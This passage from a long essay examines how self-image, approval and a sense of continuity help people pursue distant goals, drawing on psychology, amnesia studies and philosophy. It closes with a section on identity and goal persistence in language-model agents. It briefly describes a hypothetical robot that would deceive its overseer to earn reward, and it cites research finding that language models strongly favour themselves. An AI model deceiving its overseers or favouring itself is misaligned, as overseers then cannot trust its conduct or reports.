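Finally, the pleasure attaches to her picture of herself. In the thought "I'm someone who works even when my back aches", unlike a thought about the ache alone, she sees herself as another person might, so it feels good if the people she admires would be impressed. She comes to regard the motives that feel good in this way as her own, and the rest as urges that interfere. Byrnes imagines someone who likes both reading in bed and walking alone. If his friends admire outdoor types, he will think of the walk as what he really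 wants and of the book as a bad habit. If his friends were bookish, he would think the reverse, even if he enjoyed both activities just as much.

An ordinary reward for good behaviour would not produce this kind of pride. Suppose a man secretly presses a reward button whenever he notices his robot following a rule. Byrnes thinks the robot would come to want him to notice it following the rule, and would have no objection to deceiving him. The robot's reward depends only on what the man sees. Approval Reward depends on a person's own thoughts, which she can't hide from her brain, so breaking a rule in secret can feel bad too.

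Byrnes attributes all this to a few small groups of cells in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain that also helps to control hunger. He hypothesises that these groups exist, but as far as he knows, nobody has found them. Psychologists have good evidence that people care about approval, but Byrnes only conjectures that the same circuit also produces pride, norm-following and the feeling that some desires are more truly one's own.

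### A reward for the first step

An 18-year-old decides to become a doctor, which will take about fifteen years, and signs up for a chemistry class straight away. One explanation is that she hardly discounts the future at all. A daily factor of 0.999 was just about enough for a three-year degree, but over fifteen years it leaves only 0.4 per cent of a reward's value. She would need a factor of about 0.9998 to keep a third of it.

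Byrnes thinks this explanation is wrong whatever the factor. Learning from reward strengthens an action after the reward arrives, and she has never become a doctor before, so something must be rewarding her now. He claims that it is almost always Approval Reward. If her family is delighted by the plan, she may feel proud before her first class.

His other example is a man who saves for three months to buy a car. Byrnes thinks saving is pleasant on balance from the start, though it looks like putting up with something unpleasant now for something pleasant later. Going without things is a nuisance, but the saver is proud of his plan, and he tells his friends how it is going or at least imagines telling them.

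Pride of this kind could prevent a preference reversal. Suppose the saver discounts hyperbolically, with k = 0.1 per day. He can spend tonight's money on a takeaway worth 10 to him, or put it toward the car, where it will be worth 60 in ninety days. The car money is worth only 60/(1 + 0.1 × 90) = 6 to him now, so he buys the takeaway, although three months ago he would have planned to save. If saving also gives him pride worth 5 tonight, saving is worth 11 in total, and he saves. The pride changes his choice without making him more patient, because he gets it tonight and so doesn't discount it.

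Byrnes finds support in how people react to long-term plans that nobody around them admires. Some members of the effective altruism movement take well-paid jobs to give the money away. According to Byrnes, people who first hear about this usually assume the person is lying and wants the salary and status. He thinks the practice has become more common because a community now admires it. These observations are informal and have other explanations, such as the practical advice a community provides and its examples of people who have made the plan work.

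The argument about learning is also weaker than it seems, because it rules out only the slow strengthening of actions that have already been rewarded. People can also plan, and Byrnes himself stresses how good they are at it. For example, someone who has enjoyed a restaurant once can get back there a month later, even if the buses are on a holiday timetable and a street is closed. In a reply to a commenter, Byrnes says that, as a general rule, people do something either because it has regularly come just before a reward or because they have in mind something else they want and are doing this to get it.

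The future doctor could be thinking of patients. If the thought of treating them appeals to her because her brother was ill, or because she finds bodies fascinating, she can sign up for chemistry even if approval doesn't motivate her. Byrnes has a good argument that something about the plan must attract her now. But his claim that the attraction is almost always approval is an estimate, and he offers no measurements to support it.

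### Wishes about wishes

People often have desires they would rather not have. The idealised agents of decision theory mostly don't, because they care about their own desires only for what those desires lead to. Such an agent therefore wants to have the goals it already has, and Omohundro argues that it would try to preserve them.

Byrnes points out that a want can have effects even if the person never acts on it. Other people may detect it and respond. The person's own reward function may also respond to it, which is how Byrnes thinks Approval Reward works. For example, a man who notices that he wants sweets may feel bad at once because people he admires would think less of him for it. He then wishes he didn't want sweets, though he likes the taste as much as before.

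An agent without Approval Reward could still have conflicting goals. If it wanted both X and Y, it could get more of X by ceasing to want Y. Byrnes tentatively guesses that it would keep both goals and divide its time between them, because the more it had of either, the less it would want more. It would not side with one goal and be ashamed of the other. Self-reflection should only help such an agent pursue its existing goals more effectively, whereas it sometimes leads people to change their lives.

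Approval Reward pulls people toward whatever would impress those they admire and does little to preserve the desires they have now, so a self-image may not keep a person's goals stable over time. If the student's friends admire persistence, she will be proud of persisting. But if she then moves in with people who admire dropping everything to travel, the same signal could make leaving university feel like becoming who she really is.

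Byrnes mentions two steadying effects. What the student is proud of influences whom she comes to admire, which makes her desires slightly more stable. She may also want to impress a particular person several years from now, an ordinary goal that she has the usual reason to keep. Apart from these effects, her identity will be about as stable as her circle of friends and heroes.

On this view, humans need the extra signal because they are poor at acting on plans alone. A planner that acted directly on its preferences about the future would not need a reward for the first step. Byrnes expects powerful AI systems built around reinforcement learning to be planners of this sort, unless their designers deliberately add something like Approval Reward, which nobody yet knows how to do. His account therefore combines the deflationary claim, that the pull of self-image is a product of the reward function,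 with a version of the instrumental one, that most people happen to rely on this pull.

### Objections, and the case of sociopaths

One reader of Byrnes's post complained that an idea which can explain saving for a car can be stretched to explain almost anything. The reader couldn't see what it predicts that a rival theory would not. The complaint seems fair, at least for single cases, because even someone who saves for a car and tells no one may be imagining an audience. A better test would compare many savers and vary how much the people they admire care about saving.

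Another commenter thought that progress toward a goal can feel good in itself, and mentioned ageing parents who had taken up exercise only partly to please their child. Byrnes agreed that Approval Reward is one of many dozens of innate drives and that the others can also produce plans. A hungry man may drive across town for food even if doing so embarrasses him. But that trip takes an hour, and the two explanations compete only for plans that last years.

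Concern for approval might also be a learned policy. One reader argued that doing what the community approves of is sensible in an unpredictable world, because the waiter you tip today may save your life tomorrow. Byrnes replied that a merely sensible agent would drop the policy whenever it stopped being useful, just as he sometimes goes without boots in the snow now that he understands what boots are for. People can't drop their concern for approval so easily. He added that it appears early in life and persists where it brings no other benefit, though he offered these points as considerations and didn't cite studies.

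Byrnes argues that evolution made approval rewarding in itself because people are not good enough planners to seek it whenever it would be useful. He compares approval with pain. People who cannot feel pain are often careless about injuries, even when they know the damage will harm them later. Similarly, someone who had to calculate the benefits of fitting in might not get round to it.

One commenter claimed to have changed this mechanism in themselves by replacing the person whose approval they habitually imagined with a fictional type of their own choosing. They said they began to feel proud of acting in their own interest, which they had almost never felt before, and that some of their earlier emotional reactions disappeared. They called the result "a mess". If the report is accurate, it fits Byrnes's account well, since the self-image changed along with the imagined judge. But nobody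 can check it, and a person who sets out to become more selfish may succeed for other reasons.

Sociopaths provide a more natural test, because Byrnes thinks they have very little Approval Reward. He estimates that they and people like them make up about 1 per cent of humanity. He suggests that sociopaths may seek prestige as a means to something else, and that their interest in dominating people may come from a separate drive. If people needed Approval Reward to pursue distant goals, sociopaths should rarely succeed at pursuing them.

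Some evidence supports this idea. As one commenter noted, sociopaths have a reputation for laziness and impulsiveness. Byrnes attributes these traits to chronically low bodily arousal, which leaves sociopaths bored and looking for thrills, and he doubts that they support any wider conclusion. He also mentions a former boss he considers a high-functioning sociopath, who became head of research at a major American university. People seldom reach such a position without years of planning.

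If Byrnes is right about his boss, at least one person can do without the extra signal. But this is a single case, and the diagnosis comes from a former employee. Even a large study of sociopaths would be hard to interpret, because low arousal probably affects much more than their response to approval. Byrnes's claim is safest if limited to most people. He says himself that sociopaths and people who take unusual initiative are in some ways closer to the idealised planner.

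### Minsky on praise and predictability

Minsky had already given approval a similar role. In *Part II. ATTACHMENTS AND GOALS*, a chapter drafted for *The Emotion Machine* (2006), he describes a child called Carol trying to fill a cup with mud. A fork doesn't work and a spoon does, so she learns to use a spoon next time. If her mother then praises her, the goal itself becomes more respectable to her, and if her mother scolds her, she feels ashamed of having had it. Minsky concludes that people learn how to reach their goals by trial and error, but learn which goals to have through pride and shame.

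Minsky calls the people a child has become attached to her "imprimers", and only they can change her goals by praising or scolding her. When a stranger scolds Carol, the child in his example, she just learns to avoid the place where it happened. Minsky reasons that a child would be in danger if any stranger could change her goals by praising her, so natural selection would favour children who could resist. An older child can predict what an absent imprimer would think, and he suggests that this is what people call conscience. The hope of pleasing imprimers, or the fear of disappointing them, can also keep people working at things they would otherwise abandon.

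Like Byrnes, Minsky knew of no part of the brain that had been shown to do this. He also imagines a student objecting that compliments work on him even when he doesn't respect the person who gives them. Minsky replies that attachment can be only part of the explanation, because people learn the same things in several ways.

In Minsky's account, consistency has a separate origin. People enjoy correctly predicting their own behaviour from a trait such as tidiness, and that enjoyment trains them to fit the description more closely, so the imagined trait gradually becomes real. Suppose the student thinks of herself as tidy. If she clears her desk on Monday as she expected to, she enjoys having been right and is slightly more likely to clear it on Tuesday. Her imprimers may have given her the idea that she is tidy, but the process could continue without their admiration because being able to rely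 on oneself is useful.

Minsky thus needs two motives, which can conflict, while Byrnes relies mainly on one. A man who thinks of himself as lazy might be ashamed of another wasted day and still find some satisfaction in having predicted it. Minsky also thinks too much steadiness is dangerous. He warns against committing to a long plan with no way to back out, and above all against changing oneself in a way that rules out any later change.

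### Pursuing the look of a goal

Someone motivated by approval can be satisfied by things that only look like progress. In *The curse of identity*, Sotala argues that some parts of the mind evolved to make people seem impressive and win allies, and that these parts can take over a goal that someone sincerely holds. He wanted to help a cause but was drawn to prestigious work, such as writing papers or being a political party's spokesman. He realised that "prestigious" could mean whatever would best convince others that he was doing something valuable. *Three more ways identity can be a curse* describes this as a change from doing x to giving "the impression of being someone who does x".

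The student could easily make the same mistake. If she photographs her notes in the library at midnight, she looks like a dedicated chemist, and on Byrnes's account it is rewarding to imagine Zoe seeing the picture, even if the notes are useless. An hour of failing to solve a problem looks much worse but may teach her more. The pleasure that gets a plan started doesn't depend on whether the plan is working, so pride might keep her enrolled for three years while she learns little chemistry.

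There is often a less suspicious explanation, which is that people may fail to act on their goals because they have never worked out which actions would help. A student who rereads her notes instead of doing problems may not know that problems work better. Her tutor could test this by telling her. If she switches to problems, she was probably just mistaken. If she agrees but keeps rereading her notes where people can see her, Sotala's explanation becomes more likely.

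### Does psychology find a wish for consistency?

Psychologists have looked for a wish to be consistent since the 1950s, but they have had trouble separating it from the wish to look good. In Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment, which had only 20 people in each group, people told a lie about a boring task for $1 or $20. On a scale from −5 to 5, those offered $1 rated their enjoyment of the task 1.35 on average, compared with −0.05 for those offered $20 and −0.45 for people who had not been asked to lie.

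In 1971, James Tedeschi and two colleagues proposed that people in such experiments don't change their minds, and only want the experimenter to think they are consistent. Someone who takes a dollar to recommend a dull task and then calls it dull looks like a person who lies for very little money. Later experiments gave this some support, since participants reported less change of opinion when they believed a machine could detect what they really thought.

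Eddie Harmon-Jones and his colleagues tried to remove the audience in a 1996 study. Participants tasted an unpleasant drink, wrote down that they liked it and threw the paper away. Those who had felt free to refuse later rated the drink more favourably than those who had followed an instruction. This is evidence against a wish to impress the experimenter, but not against Approval Reward, which needs only an imagined audience. One of Byrnes's readers compared his idea with Adam Smith's view that people want to deserve praise, and so judge themselves as an impartial spectator would, which they can do even when alone.

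A much larger replication, published in 2024 by David Vaidis, Willem Sleegers and many colleagues, has since cast doubt on the effect itself. It involved 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. Some participants wrote an essay against their own opinion after experimenters stressed that they could refuse. Others were given little choice about writing such an essay, and a third group wrote about a neutral topic. Dissonance theory predicts that opinions will shift most among those who chose to contradict themselves, because people given little choice can explain their essay by the order, just as people paid $20 can explain their lie by the money. Vaidis and his colleagues found no significant difference between the high-choice and low-choice groups.

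People who had argued against their own opinion did end up closer to the other side than people who had written the neutral essay. But writing an argument can persuade the writer even without any drive toward consistency. The replication tested only one way of producing dissonance, and results from other methods may replicate better. However, the $1 experiment, which Velleman used as evidence that people want to make sense to themselves, relied on the same general method.

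People with a low opinion of themselves provide better evidence, because for them the wish for consistency and the wish for approval predict different choices. The psychologist William Swann argues that people want others to see them as they see themselves, a desire he calls self-verification. In a 1992 experiment, he and two colleagues told participants that one person had formed a flattering impression of them and another an unflattering one, and asked whom they would rather meet. Participants who thought well of themselves tended to choose the admirer, while those who thought badly of themselves tended to choose the critic. Some of the latter explained that the critic seemed to know them or that the meeting would go more smoothly.

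The wish for approval alone can't explain these choices, since it would have led nearly everyone to choose the admirer. But people still wanted approval. When Swann and other colleagues hurried or distracted their participants, even those with a low opinion of themselves favoured the admirer, perhaps because people can enjoy praise without thinking but need thought to compare it with their self-image. In a 2010 review, Tracy Kwang and Swann similarly found that people's feelings about feedback depended more on whether it was flattering, while their beliefs about it depended more on whether it matched their view of themselves.

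The wish for approval may also explain part of the preference for critics. Someone who expects to disappoint an admirer can avoid a painful moment later by choosing to meet the critic instead. Even so, these experiments are the best sign that people want their self-image confirmed as well as admired. They don't show that having it confirmed helps anyone pursue a long-term goal. A student who thinks she is lazy may feel understood by a tutor who agrees, without getting any closer to finishing her degree.

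Robert Cialdini, Melanie Trost and Jason Newsom designed the Preference for Consistency scale in 1995 to measure how much people differ in their desire for consistency. Its 18 statements cover the wish to be consistent, the wish to appear consistent to others, and the wish that other people be consistent. A single score therefore mixes the wish to be consistent with the wish to appear so. A woman who hates to contradict herself even in a private diary could score the same as one who minds only if somebody notices.

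Many people score low on the scale, which suggests that the wish for consistency is far from universal. In experiments by Cialdini and his colleagues, the classic effects of consistency, such as agreeing to a large request after agreeing to a small one, appeared mainly among high scorers. Presumably some low scorers still finish three-year degrees. To learn what keeps them working, psychologists would have to follow them through the three years and vary, or at least record, whose approval they had at the time.

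## People with a weak sense of a continuing self

If pursuing long-term goals requires a sense of continuing through time, people who lack that sense should fail at such goals. Researchers can look for these failures in patients whose brain injuries left them unable to recall or imagine episodes of their own lives. They can also weaken that sense in healthy people and see what changes, or listen to people who say they have never had much of it.

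Feeling that you continue over time is different from actually continuing, which people do even in dreamless sleep. It is also different from remembering your past, since a man could remember his schooldays in detail and feel that they happened to somebody else. Traits and self-image are separate too, because both could stay the same in someone who felt no link with last year's self. The people in these studies lack different things among these, so their successes and failures are evidence about different claims.

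### Choosing money with a blank future

In 1981, a man known as K.C. suffered severe brain damage in a motorcycle accident, including damage to his hippocampus, which people need to remember events. He lost all his episodic memory, which lets people mentally revisit particular events such as a graduation. He still knew facts about his life, such as that he had finished high school and that his brother had died. When the psychologist Endel Tulving asked what he would be doing the next day, K.C. paused for 15 seconds and said he didn't know. He described his state of mind as "blank".

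K.C. had episodic amnesia and could not imagine himself in the future, but *Future decision-making without episodic mental time travel* (Kwan, Craver and colleagues, 2011) found that he discounted delayed rewards about as steeply as healthy people do. This suggests that people can care about the future without being able to imagine themselves in it. *Individuals with episodic amnesia are not stuck in time* (Craver, Kwan and colleagues, 2014) points out that a man trapped in the present would place hardly any value on a delayed reward, while a man with no sense of time would always take the larger sum, however long the wait. K.C. was willing to wait, but only if the later sum was big enough.

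Kwan (2015), in *Individuals with amnesia are not stuck in time*, compared K.C. and five other men with amnesia to twenty healthy people. Participants made hypothetical choices between money now and either $100 or $2,000 later, at seven delays from a week to ten years. The first choice might be between $1,000 now and $2,000 in a year. If the participant took the immediate money, the computer offered less of it next time, and if they chose to wait, it offered more. After six choices, Kwan could estimate the immediate amount that the participant valued as much as the delayed $2,000.

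All six patients showed patience within the normal range for both rewards, between about the 25th and the 81st percentile. Five of them had scored as impaired or borderline when Kwan asked them to imagine future events. Six patients are too few to rule out a small effect of amnesia on patience, but none of them disregarded future rewards.

Kwan also asked the patients how they had decided. One estimated inflation and interest rates, as he had learned to do in his former profession. Most of the others reported a gut feeling. K.C. supposed he would put the money in the bank. None of them said they had pictured themselves spending it. They seem to have relied on general knowledge, for example that money is useful and a year is a long time to wait. That knowledge belongs to an ordinary self-model, and K.C. could use it without feeling any connection to his future self.

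Healthy people tend to become more willing to wait for a reward if they first imagine something they will be doing when it arrives. Most of Kwan's patients responded to this about as much as the healthy participants, though she had expected them not to. K.C. responded least, at the 5th percentile. Palombo, Keane and Verfaellie (2015), in *How Do Lesion Studies Elucidate the Role of the Hippocampus*, report that their own patients did not become more willing to wait. Their participants had imagined specific scenes, such as spending $54 at a bar in a month's time, whereas Kwan's had used events from their own lives, often with the help of a calendar. A patient who can't picture his granddaughter's birthday party may still know that it will happen and that he will be glad to go.

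Both laboratories found that patients choose normally when nobody asks them to imagine anything, but the money was hypothetical. Kwan cites several studies in which people discounted real and hypothetical money alike, but the patients only said what they would choose and never had to wait. Palombo and her colleagues note that rats with damage to the hippocampus do become more impulsive, and suggest that this may be because rats have to live through the delays.

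Damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, which Ciaramelli, De Luca and colleagues (2021) studied in *The role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in reward valuation and future thinking*, has a clearer effect. It causes people to discount future rewards steeply and makes it harder for them to imagine future events. Patients with hippocampal damage also have trouble imagining the future but don't discount steeply, so poor imagination alone probably doesn't explain the impatience.

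In *Temporal Construal Effects Are Independent of Episodic Future Thought* (2022), Rosenbaum, Halilova and colleagues tested 21 patients: 8 with damage to the hippocampus or connected areas and 13 with frontal damage. Healthy people think of near events concretely and distant ones in terms of their purpose. For example, they think of studying tomorrow as reading a textbook, and of studying next year as doing well in school. Most of the patients did the same, even if they were bad at imagining the future. Some of those with frontal damage did not, possibly because they had trouble forming and keeping intentions. Such trouble would affect the chemistry student whether or not she could picture her graduation.

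*Subjective Time in Dementia*, however, reports that people with Alzheimer's disease or mild cognitive impairment discount future rewards more steeply the worse they are at remembering their past and imagining their future. These conditions can affect many parts of the brain, so something other than these difficulties may cause the impatience. But the finding makes it risky to generalise from a handful of patients with unusual injuries.

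### Real projects

Choosing between two sums of money takes a few seconds and requires no further work. The student may have preferred a degree in three years to a job straight away, but she then had 450 evenings of work ahead of her. On each of them she had to remember that she was taking a degree and roughly where she had got to. Amnesia makes this difficult too, so a patient may drop out of a course because he can't remember last week's lesson rather than because he feels no connection to the person who enrolled.

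Patients have had mixed success with their actual projects. H.C., a woman whose hippocampus has been about half the normal size on each side since infancy, makes choices about money that resemble those of healthy people. According to *Imagining Other People's Experiences in a Person with Impaired Episodic Memory*, she graduated from an ordinary high school and completed a year of technical college. She then left a cookery programme after a year, though people with normal memories sometimes do the same.

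Others have needed more help. *Impaired spatial and non-spatial configural learning in patients with hippocampal pathology* describes Jon, who attended a normal school until he was 18. His memory makes work difficult, though he has a job as a gardener's assistant. *Social cognition in a case of amnesia with neurodevelopmental mechanisms* describes M.L., a man who has had a caretaker since he was 20 to help him plan, keep appointments and manage his money. *Using recognition testing to support semantic learning in developmental amnesia* reports that young people with this condition generally depend more on their families and teachers than others their age do. These people need someone or something to keep track of their plans, and there is no sign that a stronger feeling of being the same person would replace that help.

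The most successful case is a woman known as Angie. According to the science magazine Undark, she was 29, teaching and working on a PhD, when a car crash in 1985 left her with severe amnesia. At first she lost her friends, her fiancé and her job. By the age of 50, she was coping remarkably well with everyday life, although her memory was still profoundly impaired. *Effects of hippocampal amnesia on discourse following traumatic brain injury* (2011), which apparently describes the same woman under the initials AK, reports that she succeeded academically and professionally, was good at hiding her condition, and was keenly aware of herself and of what she couldn't do. She used this accurate self-model to compensate for her memory loss.

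Some people have normal factual memory but can't relive their past, which makes them a better test. MinnPost (2015) reported on a study of three such adults, aged 40, 49 and 52, who learned and recalled information normally and held professional jobs. The University of Toronto's *Living in the third person* explains that people with this condition may be unable to see themselves in events from their own lives, even when family and friends describe what happened. Salim, Dickson and Collings (2026), in *Fragments of Self*, describe a 60-year-old military veteran with the same lifelong difficulty. He went to a memory clinic only because recent conflicts with other people had made him worry about dementia. He scored 95 out of 100 on a test of his mental abilities and had no trouble functioning.

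The researchers set out to describe healthy people with an unusual kind of memory, so we can't infer from their cases how often such people fail. But one person who keeps up a career without reliving the past is enough to refute the claim that everyone needs to relive it. The cases count against a constitutive claim that vivid memory is part of acting over time, but not against Korsgaard's, because she requires only that people regard themselves as one continuing agent.

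### Making the future self less familiar

Bartels and Urminsky (2011), in *On Intertemporal Selfishness*, tried to change people's sense of continuity without affecting their memories. They drew on Parfit's idea that people may care less about a future self who will be less like them. They measured "connectedness" by asking people how much they expected their personality, values, goals and so on to stay the same, so someone could score low without doubting that she would still exist.

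In their first experiment, the researchers approached 141 university students a week or two before graduation. Some students read that graduation would radically change who they were, and others read that their identity had been fixed since adolescence. All then chose between a $120 gift card in a week and a larger one in a year, knowing they might receive one of their choices. Those who had read about change wanted an extra $67 on average to wait the year, compared with $51 for the others. The passage they read accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variation in the students' patience.

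The students who expected to change might have worried about picking a gift card they wouldn't want later. In a second experiment, with 118 young adults, Bartels and Urminsky let half the participants put off choosing the shop until the card became usable. This option made people more patient in general, but reading about change reduced their patience by a similar amount with or without it.

In their next experiment, Bartels and Urminsky told all 97 participants that the evidence on whether people change was mixed. They asked some participants how easily they could think of two reasons why their identity would stay the same over the next year, and asked the others about ten reasons. Ten sounds difficult, and the ten-reason group rated their connection to their future selves at 4.29 out of 6, against 4.71 for the two-reason group. This small difference in feeling went with quite a large difference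 in patience. The two-reason group valued money a year away at about 65 per cent of its face value, and the ten-reason group at only 48 per cent. The two-reason group was also willing to wait 1.8 months longer when imagining buying a laptop whose price was falling.

A fourth experiment, with 71 adults, separated patience from consistency. Bartels and Urminsky estimated that a reward kept 82 per cent of its value over a year for people in the more connected group and 70 per cent for those in the less connected one. If those rates stayed constant for three years, the student's degree would keep 55 per cent of its value in the first case and 34 per cent in the second. But the groups did not differ detectably in how much more steeply they discounted over a month than over a year, which is the pattern that produces preference reversals. Feeling close to her future self might therefore make the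 student value her degree more on Sunday without stopping her from changing her mind on Tuesday. (With so few participants, a modest effect on consistency could have gone unnoticed.)

In the last experiment, Bartels and Urminsky measured people's natural sense of connectedness and tested their patience three weeks later. Among the 57 students who took part both times, the correlation was 0.29, so connectedness accounted for about 8 per cent of the differences in patience. An earlier study by the economist Shane Frederick found no correlation.

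The whole series calls for some caution because most of its main results are only fairly narrowly significant, with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05. If the true effects are as small as they look, experiments of this size should sometimes miss them. Large independent replications would make the findings much more convincing.

Imagining future events, a related technique, is better supported by evidence. In 2022, the psychologists Rösch, Stramaccia and Benoit combined 174 results from 48 articles and found that it made people's choices more patient by an average of 0.44 standard deviations. The effect remained after they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. But imagining a holiday next June may make the reward more attractive without making anyone feel more like the person who will enjoy it.

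The psychologist Hal Hershfield has tried to make people feel closer to their future selves by showing them what they may look like when they are old. In a 2011 experiment by Hershfield and his colleagues, about fifty people looked into a virtual-reality mirror and saw either their current face or a version of it aged to about 70. They then divided an imaginary $1,000 among several uses. Those who had seen the older face put an average of $172 into a retirement fund, compared with $80 for the others. A further experiment suggested that the face had to be their own, since a stranger's aged face did not have the same effect.

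Hershfield and other colleagues later tested the idea on real savings in Mexico. In their study of roughly 50,000 people, published in 2023, those who had the chance to see an aged picture of themselves were about 16 per cent more likely to pay into a pension account. This is better evidence than an experiment with an imaginary $1,000, but if few people would have contributed anyway, the increase is still small in absolute terms.

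The pictures may not work the way Bartels and Urminsky's passages do. An aged face shows people how much they will change, and Bartels and Urminsky found that expecting change made people less patient. Perhaps seeing the picture convinces people that they will be that old person, whatever that person is like. Or it may just remind them vividly that old age is coming and costs money.

These experiments give the instrumental claim modest support, because a sense of connection seems to make some people more willing to wait. But they don't show that anyone needs that sense of connection to wait. The students who expected to change a lot would still wait a year for enough money, much as K.C. would. The experiments also fit the deflationary claim quite well. If people care less about their future when they have to think of ten reasons instead of two, their concern for it varies with circumstances,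 as other desires do.

### People who feel they were not there

In *Against Narrativity* (2004), Galen Strawson divides people by how they experience themselves in time. Diachronic people naturally think of their present self as something that existed in the past and will exist in the future, while Episodic people don't. Strawson considers himself Episodic. He knows that he is a human being who had a childhood, and he remembers parts of it from the inside, but he doesn't feel that the self he is aware of now was present then. He objects to philosophers who say that everyone experiences life as a kind of story, or that everyone should.

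Strawson has had a long career as a philosopher. He guesses from their writings that Michel de Montaigne, Virginia Woolf and Iris Murdoch were Episodic too. If he is right about Murdoch, an Episodic person wrote 26 novels. But she may have felt differently while working from how she seems in her writing. People who describe their own temperament can also be wrong about what keeps them working, so Strawson's testimony is good evidence that he lacks a sense of a continuing self, but weaker evidence about what keeps him working without it.

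The LessWrong commenter who expects a new being to replace him at every moment still looks after that being, and an Episodic novelist could likewise want her book to exist. Each morning she would find the manuscript and her notes on the desk, still want the book to exist, and write another page. She could do this without feeling that she was the person who wrote chapter one, as long as she knew what happens in it.

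Defenders of the narrative view reply that such people have a story about themselves without noticing it. The philosopher Marya Schechtman argues that a self-narrative can be implicit, as long as it shapes how the person lives and the person can explain parts of it when asked. The Episodic novelist signs a contract for next year, expects to be the one who gets paid, and is embarrassed about a rude e-mail she sent yesterday. On Schechtman's view, this shows that the novelist understands her life as one continuing whole.

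Strawson anticipated a version of this reply. Some people say that even making coffee involves a narrative, because you have to think ahead and do things in the right order. He answers that if they mean only this, the claim is trivial. That seems fair, at least for long-term goals. Someone who knows what she did yesterday and what she has promised to do next year has a self-model that extends through time, and calling it a story adds little. K.C. had some of this knowledge too. When researchers gave him 15 events from his life, he put 10 in the right order and didn't know about 4 of the others.

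The narrativists' reply therefore defends only a weaker version of the constitutive claim. Anyone who pursues a goal for years may well have to understand herself as the person who began it and will carry it on, and none of these people is a clear counterexample. But the novelist can know this only as a fact about herself. If so, the stronger claim, that she must feel her continuity or see her life as a story, is probably false.

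These people may also have a good self-image. K.C. was a daredevil before his accident and quiet and calm after it, and when researchers asked him to describe himself, he described his later personality. Strawson says that he has a good grasp of his own personality but no interest in what he has made of his life. Neither man shows that people can do without an ideal they try to live up to. An Episodic novelist might feel no connection to her earlier self who started the book, and still throw away a lazy chapter because she isn't the kind of writer who publishes lazy work.

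## Identity and goal persistence in language-model agents

An Episodic novelist can continue her book each morning because her manuscript and notes are on the desk. Language-model agents rely even more heavily on written records. Each agent combines a language model with a program that calls the model repeatedly and carries out the actions it writes, such as searching a database. The model is a neural network that produces text in response to text. By editing text, researchers can change an agent's goal, its memories or its description of itself while leaving the other two alone, which they can't do with a person.

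### What counts as the agent

Suppose a museum runs an agent called Iris to catalogue 40,000 old photographs. The agent's program sends the model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, with every call. The prompt identifies the model as Iris, a careful archivist, and gives it the goal of finding a date and place for every photograph.

"Iris" could mean the weights, the numbers the developer fixed by training the model, although thousands of other customers may be using the same weights under other names. It could mean one running instance, a session that ends when the program closes it. It could mean the persona of the careful archivist, which a different model could play tomorrow. Or it could mean the whole system, including the model, the program, the half-finished catalogue and any notes.

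If the program starts a new session every morning, no instance lasts as long as the job. If the museum switches to a newer model in March, the weights change too. The cataloguing could continue through both changes, so for a goal that takes months, the whole system is the most natural candidate for the agent.

### The case that weak identity undermines agency

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position: Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, argue that language-model agents lack a stable identity. They hold that observers must be able to tell an agent apart from its surroundings, and that the agent must have some continuity within a session, persist from one session to the next, and not contradict itself.

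They think language models make all of these hard to meet. A model keeps no record between calls, so Iris can use yesterday's findings only if the program supplies them again. The model generates its words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. A small change in wording can also change the answer a lot. The model receives everything as text, including the descriptions of Iris and the museum, so it is hard to say where the agent ends and its environment begins.

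Perrier and Bennett accept that supplying earlier exchanges makes an agent more consistent, but object that this apparent persistence depends on how somebody selects and summarises the record, and isn't a property of the model. That is true, but it counts against Iris's persistence only if Iris is the model alone, rather than the whole system, including the notes. People also rely heavily on things outside their heads to stay consistent, as the student does with her timetable.

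The two researchers don't want anyone to give up on language-model agents. They want developers to measure identity before and after deployment, and Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Agent Identity Evals*, propose five measures:

- Identifiability: researchers start the agent many times from one prompt and ask who it is. If 14 of 20 copies of Iris give the expected description, the score is 0.7.
- Continuity: the share of facts from earlier in a session that the agent can still use.
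- Consistency: how often it gives compatible answers to differently worded versions of one question.
- Persistence: how similar its accounts of itself and its goals remain from session to session.
- Recovery: how far it returns to its original self-description after someone has misled and then corrected it.

Five experiments tested these measures on agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Identifiability was 0 in all five because the agents could not reliably state their names and roles. Persistence was 0 in two and 1 in the other three.

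The agents then had to fill in a plan over a few turns, choosing tools from a list for each stage, while another model inserted irrelevant text. Some planned well even though they still scored 0 for identifiability, especially when they had supporting tools. Agents whose software retrieved stored memories planned worse than agents without this help, although both groups had perfect persistence scores. The only hint of a link between identity and planning was that agents that failed the consistency test also produced mediocre plans.

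These results don't support the view that an agent must know who it is to plan, but they are weak evidence about long-term goals. GPT-4o-mini produced the plans, wrote the reference answers and did the grading. The agents also received the outline of each plan in advance, and three to five turns show little about whether an agent would keep to a plan for weeks.

### Talking like a stable self

An agent might also pass every identity test and still act out of character. Perrier and Bennett (2026) explain how in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*. A model can respond only to the text it is currently processing. Suppose the museum forbids Iris to publish photographs of children, and the program looks up this rule only when it seems relevant. If someone asks Iris about the rule, the program finds it and Iris answers correctly. But if the program doesn't look it up when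 Iris is choosing pictures for the website, the rule doesn't affect the choice.

Perrier and Bennett divide an agent's activity into short stretches and define two scores. Weak persistence is the share of stretches in which every part of the agent's identity is present at some step. Strong persistence, which can never exceed weak persistence, is the share in which all the parts are present at the same step. If Iris's name, role and rule each appear in all ten stretches, but all appear at the same step in only four, weak persistence is 1 and strong persistence is 0.4.

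This could explain why retrieved memories made planning worse, since each search may bring back a different fragment and leave out the rest. However, the strong score treats every part of an identity the same. Iris needs its goal and rules at the moment it acts, but not its name, to catalogue photographs properly.

Language models tend to deny that they have a self. Yet *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025), a study using about 20,000 queries, found that models that make such denials strongly favour themselves. A model's account of its own identity, whether it claims or denies having one, is therefore poor evidence of how it will behave.

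### How long a task they can finish

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, published by the AI evaluation organisation METR, defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert would need, at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time. In May 2026, METR estimated this horizon at 16 hours or more for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which was near the limit of METR's tests. METR warned that measurements at this level are noisy, according to the newsletter *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*.

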